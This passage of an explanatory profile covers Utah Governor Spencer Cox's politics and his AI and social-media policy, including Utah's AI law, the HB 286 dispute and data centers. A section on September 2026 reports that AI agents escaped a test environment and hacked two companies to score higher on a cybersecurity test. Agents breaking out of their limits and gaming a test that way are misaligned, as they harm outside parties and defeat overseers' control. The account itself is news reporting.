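By then Cox had reversed his opposition to Donald Trump. In 2016 he backed Marco Rubio and then Ted Cruz for the Republican nomination, said Trump did not represent goodness or kindness, and voted for neither Trump nor Hillary Clinton. In 2020 he wrote in another name. After the attack on the US Capitol on January 6, 2021, he said Trump had incited the violence and should resign. As late as February 2024 he said Republicans would be making "a huge mistake" if they nominated Trump again.

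On July 13, 2024, a gunman tried to kill Donald Trump at a rally in Pennsylvania. Cox wrote to Trump that God had saved his life and that he could now do what nobody else could, "unify and save our country." Cox endorsed Trump that month and told reporters that he expected plenty of disagreements but would do everything he could to help.

The timing of the endorsement only partly supports the suspicion that Cox was protecting himself in a party that had just booed him. He had already won his primary, when endorsing Trump would have helped him most, but a popular Republican president could still make life difficult for a governor. The more serious criticism applies even if his stated reasons were sincere. Trump's survival did not change what Trump had done in January 2021, and Cox had just spent a year telling Americans to stop treating opponents with contempt, which is hard to reconcile with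 supporting a candidate known for insulting his opponents.

In his letter, Cox also made a prediction that, by his own account, has not come true. In November 2025 he said that Trump had not "prioritized" unity in the first year of his second term, according to *Cox says he's writing a book but has no plans to run*. A year later he said the president "certainly shares blame" for Republican losses in the midterm elections but insisted that the two had a good relationship, Woodruff reported in *Governor says Utah GOP leaders need to 'listen more' following election losses* (2026).

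### The killing of Charlie Kirk

On September 10, 2025, a gunman killed Charlie Kirk, a conservative activist and Trump ally, while Kirk was speaking at Utah Valley University. Cox called it a political assassination. Two days later, when he announced the arrest of a 22-year-old Utah man, he asked Americans to find an "off-ramp" from political violence and urged young people to build a different political culture from the one they had inherited.

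Cox's response to Charlie Kirk's killing carried the same message as Disagree Better, his NGA campaign, and reached far more people than the campaign had. Some of Trump's allies wanted a Republican governor to show anger, and others objected when Cox said he had prayed that the killer would be from another state or country. Cox later designated the first anniversary of the killing "Charlie Kirk Day" in Utah.

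By November 2025 Cox had a book contract with Penguin Press, according to KUER's *Cox has a higher profile and a book deal* (2025). The book, which came out in 2026, is about political polarization and urges readers to de-escalate their disagreements. Cox told an interviewer that he was "not running for anything" and did not want people to read the book as a campaign document, according to the Washington Examiner's *Utah Gov. Spencer Cox puts an end to rumors*.

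### Power lines across the West

Cox's other national work includes an energy program, Operation Gigawatt, which aims to expand Utah's power supply. By January 2026 it had broken ground on a nuclear test reactor and launched a nuclear hub in Brigham City, with plans for a factory and worker training.

New power plants are of limited use without lines to carry their electricity, and those lines often cross several states. On June 30, 2026, at a Western Governors' Association meeting in Park City, Cox and governors from several other states announced a task force to speed up transmission line construction and improve coordination between states, according to Beal-Cvetko's *Gov. Cox announces task force to improve energy grids in Western states* (2026). It is too early to judge the results.

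### November 2026

Republicans lost 16 seats in the Utah House in the November 2026 midterm elections. They kept control of both chambers but no longer have two-thirds of the House, according to the certified results in Beal-Cvetko's *Utah board votes unanimously to certify the midterm election results* (2026). They had held veto-proof majorities in both chambers since 1998.

Cox said that the national mood had played "an enormous role" in Republicans' legislative losses, but he also blamed legislators for ignoring the public, starting with redistricting. In 2018 Utahns voted for an independent commission to draw electoral maps. The legislature repealed the law and drew a congressional map that split Salt Lake County, the most Democratic part of the state, among four Republican districts. In The Salt Lake Tribune's *Ignoring voters on redistricting led to GOP's big Utah Legislature loss*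 (2026), Cox maintained that legislators had the authority to do this, but said "just because you can doesn't mean you should." He also mentioned data centers and a 2025 law that stripped public employees' unions of bargaining rights. Opponents of that law gathered more than 250,000 signatures for a referendum, and legislators repealed it before the vote. The law's sponsor lost his seat in November.

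Cox later said he felt somewhat "vindicated." That is only partly justified, because he had signed both the congressional map and the union law. Legislators might well have overridden a veto, but it would have put his warnings on the record in a way that voters could see.

He can no longer use that defense. House Republicans now need votes from outside their party to reach the 50 required for an override. All 56 representatives who voted to override his veto of HB 11 were Republicans, so that veto would probably have stood in a House like the new one. The change has limits, since Democrats sometimes joined Republicans in overriding Herbert's vetoes and, as the political scientist Adam Brown points out, a veto can stop a bill but can't pass one.

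Cox doesn't expect to use his new power much more often. He thinks legislative leaders have learned from the election and won't bring forward the most unpopular bills. If he is right, the power's effect will be hard to measure, because it will mainly be to keep bills from being introduced and to get legislators to accept changes before a vote.

Soon after his re-election in 2024, Cox said "this will be my last term. There's no question about it," according to FOX 13's *Headed into second term, Cox says it will be his last*. His advisers had told him not to announce this. He has also repeatedly ruled out running for president in 2028, most firmly at a Politico event in Washington in February 2026, Deseret News (2026) reported. He has two regular legislative sessions left, in 2027 and 2028, with a House that can't override his vetoes on Republican votes alone.

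## What has he done and argued about social media and artificial intelligence?

Cox now tells audiences to hate social media companies, but one of his first vetoes, in March 2021, blocked a bill to regulate them. The bill would have made large platforms tell Utah users how they moderate posts and let them appeal removals. Its supporters thought the platforms were silencing conservatives. Cox, who has vetoed few bills, rejected it amid doubts that it was constitutional.

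Two years later, the debate had shifted from adults' political speech to children's mental health, and Cox now supported regulation. In March 2023 he signed two laws on minors' social media accounts. They required platforms to check users' ages, get a parent's consent before giving anyone under 18 an account, and lock minors out overnight unless a parent changed the setting. They also let families sue over features that addict children.

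NetChoice, a trade group whose members include Meta and Google, sued before the laws took effect. In 2024 the legislature replaced them with versions it hoped would survive in court. The main new law no longer required consent to open an account, but it made platforms set minors' accounts to strict privacy by default and turn off features such as autoplay and endless scrolling. In September 2024, three weeks before the law was due to take effect, the federal judge Robert Shelby blocked it, ruling that it probably violated the First Amendment. The state appealed. Shelby's order did not affect a companion law that lets families sue when a platform's algorithm harms a child's mental health.

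Utah has had more success suing social media companies than regulating them. It expects $212 million from a 2026 settlement with Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram. A consumer protection suit has a legal advantage over laws like the ones Cox signed, because it targets specific alleged misconduct by one company and doesn't restrict in advance how everyone may use a website.

Before he was governor, Cox, a former telecommunications executive, often championed the rise of technology on college campuses, according to KSL's *Humankind reckoning*. But he now says that social media was used to "strip mine our souls." At Utah's first AI summit, in December 2025, he told technology executives, "You do not hate these companies enough," and warned AI companies not to go the same way, FOX 13 reported. *About the Initiative*, the state's account of its Pro-Human AI Initiative, also traces the program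 to "hard-won experience with social media." Cox concludes that government should set limits on AI early, before companies have built their businesses around harmful products.

### How Utah's AI law works

Utah's main AI law dates from March 2024, when Cox signed the Artificial Intelligence Policy Act. It has three parts.

Under the first, a company that deceives a customer through a chatbot is as responsible as if an employee had done it, and can't defend itself by blaming the AI. This mostly confirms existing consumer protection law, but it settles a question companies might otherwise have argued in court.

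The second part requires disclosure. Under the original act, a business using generative AI to talk to customers had to disclose it if a customer asked. People in licensed occupations, such as doctors, had to disclose it without being asked. In 2025 legislators limited the requirement for licensed occupations to high-risk conversations, such as those in which the AI collects sensitive information and gives medical, legal or financial advice.

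The third and most unusual part created a state Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy. The office can sign an agreement with a company that wants to test a product whose legal status is unclear. The agreement limits the test and sets safeguards. In return, the state can reduce penalties or give the company time to fix a violation before penalizing it.

ElizaChat, a company developing a mental health chatbot for teenagers, signed the first of these agreements. Utah requires a license to practice therapy, and it was unclear when friendly advice from a chatbot became unlicensed treatment. The agreement gave the company a chance to correct certain violations before the state punished it. The office also studied AI in mental health more broadly, and its research contributed to HB 452, a 2025 law that requires mental health chatbots to disclose that they are AI and protects what users tell them.

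This is a sensible way to write rules for a new technology as long as the office can tell a good product from a bad one, which the state's pandemic technology contracts show it can't always do.

Cox presents the model as a middle way between leaving companies alone and telling them what to build. He said in June 2025 that AI companies "actually support what we're doing," according to Deseret News. Their support is ambiguous evidence, since companies also like rules that require little of them. In December he made a broader case in *National Review* with Margaret Busse, who runs the state's Department of Commerce, and Jefferson Moss, his economic development director. Utah Policy's *America needs AI that is pro-human* summarizes their argument that the United States needs a strong national framework to stay competitive but must also protect families, workers and people's control over their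 own lives.

### The fight over preemption

Cox soon had to defend this model. In May 2025 the US House passed President Trump's tax and spending bill, which included a 10-year ban on state AI regulation. A later Senate version offered states a share of $500 million in AI infrastructure grants if they paused enforcement of their AI laws. Cox said several House members had told his team they didn't know the ban was in the bill when they voted for it.

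Utah's Republicans united against the ban. Doug Fiefia, a first-year state representative who had worked at Google, wrote a letter to the state's congressional delegation that legislative leaders and 62 state legislators signed. On June 27 Cox and 16 other Republican governors asked congressional leaders to remove the ban. They endorsed the rest of the bill and Trump's goal of American dominance in AI, but said Congress was taking away states' power to protect their citizens without a serious public debate. The Senate removed the ban a few days later.

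Supporters of federal preemption, in which federal law overrides state law, have a good argument. A company usually trains a model once and offers it everywhere, so one large state's rule about training can determine what people in the other 49 can use. States enacted 145 AI-related laws in 2025, almost 50 percent more than the year before. Large companies can hire lawyers to follow them all, but a start-up may not be able to. In January 2026, Americans for Prosperity's *AFP Federal AI Preemption Coalition Letter* (2026) proposed that Congress override only certain state laws, and only temporarily, while it developed a lasting framework.

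Cox accepts much of this. He said in 2025 that "a hodgepodge" of state laws would make the country fall behind in a global race. Kirk Cullimore, the state senator who sponsored most of Utah's AI laws, even thought Congress could reasonably discourage states from restricting the kind of technology that companies develop. Both men objected that the proposed ban was too broad because it would also block laws like Utah's, which regulate how businesses use AI. Another weakness is that a temporary ban helps only if Congress uses the time to write something better.

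At the summit on December 2, Cox launched his "pro-human" AI initiative, which covers the workforce, industry, state government, universities, public policy and learning. Its two principles are that people should stay in charge of AI and that AI should expand human abilities. The state planned to spend $10 million on workforce skills, including new courses in AI, energy, semiconductors and quantum computing at schools and colleges.

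Cox also said government shouldn't tell companies how to develop AI, but once a company used it to give his child a sexualized chatbot, "then it's my business and it's the government's business." He would have preferred that Congress pass a law, but if it could not, "then the states must act" (Cabrera, 2025, *‘States must act’*).

Nine days later Trump signed an executive order directing the attorney general to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. Trump said companies couldn't invest if they needed "50 different approvals from 50 different states." Just before the signing, Cox called for a different order "focused on human flourishing" that would let states protect children. Fiefia told KSL, in *Some Utah Republicans push back on Trump's order on AI regulation*, that he supported a single national framework but that Congress had to write it. He said the order threatened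 states' funding without setting a federal standard to replace their laws.

### HB 286

The White House opposed HB 286, Fiefia's bill for the 2026 session. The bill would have required large frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models, to assess catastrophic risks and harms to children, publish safety and child-protection plans, and report safety incidents to the state's AI office. It would also have protected whistleblowers and set civil penalties. Fiefia said the death of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, had inspired the bill. Raine's family alleges in a lawsuit that ChatGPT encouraged him to kill himself.

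A House committee approved HB 286 unanimously. On February 12, the White House sent Utah a memo calling it "an unfixable bill that goes against the Administration's AI agenda," according to KUER's *Trump is pressuring Utah on an AI bill*. (*White House AI Policy Update*, from the law firm Mintz, dates the memo to February 15.) Trump's order had listed child safety among the kinds of state law that a federal framework should leave alone. The White House could argue that the bill went well beyond children, and Mintz points out that the order didn't exempt every law that mentions them, but the White House didn't make that argument in its one-line memo. Michael McKell, the bill's state Senate sponsor, said the White House had raised national security concerns but did not explain them.

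Cox was asked about the dispute at a Politico event in Washington that month and said that "regulation should be left to the states." He said it was one thing for a company to develop a model while competing with China, but another to start "selling sexualized chatbots to kids in my state." He said he would step in if that happened, and that "the Supreme Court is going to back me up."

That last prediction is plausible for sexual material, since the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law in 2025 that requires pornographic websites to check users' ages. Utah's defeat before Judge Shelby suggests that the state would have a harder time defending broader limits on what chatbots can say to minors.

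Cox's remarks also defended Utah's right to pass a bill like HB 286, which is different from supporting the bill. His own distinction would have covered only half of it, the child-protection plans, which dealt with products that companies sell to Utahns. The other half, the catastrophic risk assessments, dealt with how companies develop powerful models, which he had said in December was not the government's business.

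The bill had already stalled in the House when the memo arrived, and it did not become law. In March, state legislators from around the country used *State Lawmaker Letter Let States Legislate on AI* (2026) to ask the White House to stop trying to block such bills, including those from Republican legislatures. Fiefia called the memo the start of a "future partnership."

### September 2026

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a locked testing environment and reached the open internet. They had hacked into at least two companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to try to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the breach had forced the company to pause its training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). By mid-September, Altman and the heads of Anthropic, Google DeepMind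 and SpaceX had all called for a global slowdown in AI development.

On CBS's *Face the Nation* on September 13, Cox responded to House Speaker Mike Johnson, who had said that morning that Congress should resist imposing a moratorium. Cox said Johnson did not need to worry about Congress acting, because not acting is "kind of all they do." He also said that the Hugging Face incident should concern everyone and that the people who knew most about AI were the most worried.

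In CBS News' *Utah governor on AI, mail-in ballots, gas prices and national debt* (2026), Cox said that "the possibility of an existential event happening is growing," and much faster than anyone had projected. "I think our thinking on this is kind of moving for sure," he said. He ruled out a moratorium or "shutting things down." He said that government often gets such things wrong too, but that it should take part in discussions with the companies, as it did in Utah.

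The next day he published an open letter asking Congress for a "consistent national framework" for frontier AI. KSL's *Utah governor calls on Congress to create 'framework' for AI safety* lists four specific requests, two of which closely resemble parts of HB 286:

- Developers would have to report safety incidents. HB 286 would have sent those reports to Utah's AI office.
- Employees who raise concerns would have legal protection, as they would have had under HB 286.
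- Independent evaluators would examine the most advanced models. This goes further than HB 286, which asked companies to assess their own risks and publish summaries.
- The United States would block the sale to China of components needed for advanced AI, which no state could do by itself.

Cox also urged the leading laboratories to make sure "model capability does not outpace controllability," and asked other states to adopt pro-human AI. Trump wrote the same day that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART" president and that there was a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centers. Cox had endorsed Trump two years earlier, but the letter put him openly at odds with the president on a subject Trump cared about.

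On October 6 Cox turned to the one part of government that he can direct without Congress or the legislature. He signed an executive order on how state agencies use AI. KSL's *Utah governor signs order for 'pro-human' AI integration into state government* describes the main duties it assigns:

| Who | Duty |
|---|---|
| Department of Government Operations | Lead AI projects across the state, guard against cyberattacks and "rogue AI agents," and set up a secure digital identity system |
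| Technology and human resources divisions | Train all state agency employees to use AI, with extra training for each agency's AI lead |
| Other agencies | Look for affordable uses of AI, disclose its role in decisions, and have a person review automated decisions that affect individual rights |

The last duty matters most to the public, because an error in an automated system could cause someone to lose a benefit or a license. How much it protects people will depend on whether reviewers have the time and authority to overrule the software. Cox said the choice between innovation and safety in government was "a false one."

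### Has he changed his mind?

Cox's position on regulating AI has changed, but by less than his two best-known statements suggest. In December 2025 he said government should not tell companies how to develop AI, and nine months later he asked Congress for guardrails on its development. The request for federal action was not new, because he had already called for a national framework in *National Review* that December. Guardrails such as incident reporting, whistleblower protections and outside testing also leave most decisions about how to build a model to the company. His plea to the laboratories about controllability goes further, but he did not propose it as a law.

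Still, the Hugging Face incident exposed a gap in Cox's old position. He had wanted government to step in when a company put AI to harmful use. OpenAI's agents did their damage during a test, before any customer was involved, so a rule about products would have come too late. On television, Cox cited the incident and warnings AI executives had issued in the previous 24 hours, but he didn't spell out this reasoning. Changing his mind on that evidence was reasonable, though it would have been more impressive in February, when a legislator from his own party needed help with a bill on the same risks.

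Cox's claim that regulation "should be left to the states" conflicts with asking Congress to supervise frontier AI developers. His narrower claim, that states should be free to protect residents from harmful products, fits well with a federal law on how companies build and test AI models. That claim also fits his December argument that states must act when Congress won't, which was always partly a complaint about Congress.

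The radio reporter Porter Huntsman (2026) reported in *Governor Cox Calls On AI Framework* that Cox said the AI framework should be a "national floor" and not a ceiling. A floor lets each state add stricter rules of its own. That is fine for chatbots sold to children, but if states can also add rules on frontier development, companies will face the hodgepodge of state rules that Cox himself warned about.

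A group of governors has since offered a partial answer. In October Wes Moore of Maryland, the Democrat who chairs the National Governors Association (NGA), began forming a bipartisan council on AI, and Cox became one of its four leaders. The NGA's *Governors Call for AI Action* (2026) set out the council's recommendations on November 22. The federal government would handle national and international risks from AI development, and states would govern how people and organizations use AI within the states' own responsibilities. The council also wants independent safety reviews of advanced models and mandatory reports of serious incidents, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *‘Humans must stay in control’*. This division is close to the one Cox proposed in December 2025, but the council adds oversight of developers. The four governors urged Congress to be careful about overriding state laws, which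 leaves open whether a state could still pass something like HB 286.

### Data centers

Cox has had more trouble with his own constituents than with Washington over the data centers that AI needs. He has generally wanted Utah to have them as long as their owners pay. "We should be supporting these data centers," he said in February 2026, but that "doesn't mean we should be handing out favors." He added that the companies had more money than any in history and could build the centers themselves, according to Route Fifty's *Republican governor asserts states’ right to legislate AI*. He said changes to Utah's energy laws, which allow new power production for very large users, would keep other customers from paying for AI through their electricity bills.

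That position came under strain when Cox backed a data center project in Box Elder County, in northwestern Utah, and met public opposition, some of which went beyond the site. One resident asked in a letter to the editor why Utah was building AI infrastructure before it had rules for the technology. *Utah is already answering the call on AI governance* (2026), a reply in The Salt Lake Tribune, called the question fair but argued that the state was already leading on such rules. The two letters were partly about different things, since laws on chatbots and disclosure do not address a data center's demand for land, water and power.

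On May 29, 2026, Cox signed an executive order creating a statewide framework for evaluating and developing large data center projects. The order assumed that Utah would keep building them and aimed to make the state's evaluations more consistent. By October, the Associated Press was describing Cox and Greg Abbott of Texas as Republican governors "cracking down" on data center development (Sloan, 2026, *Wes Moore forms bipartisan governors group on AI, citing federal inaction*).
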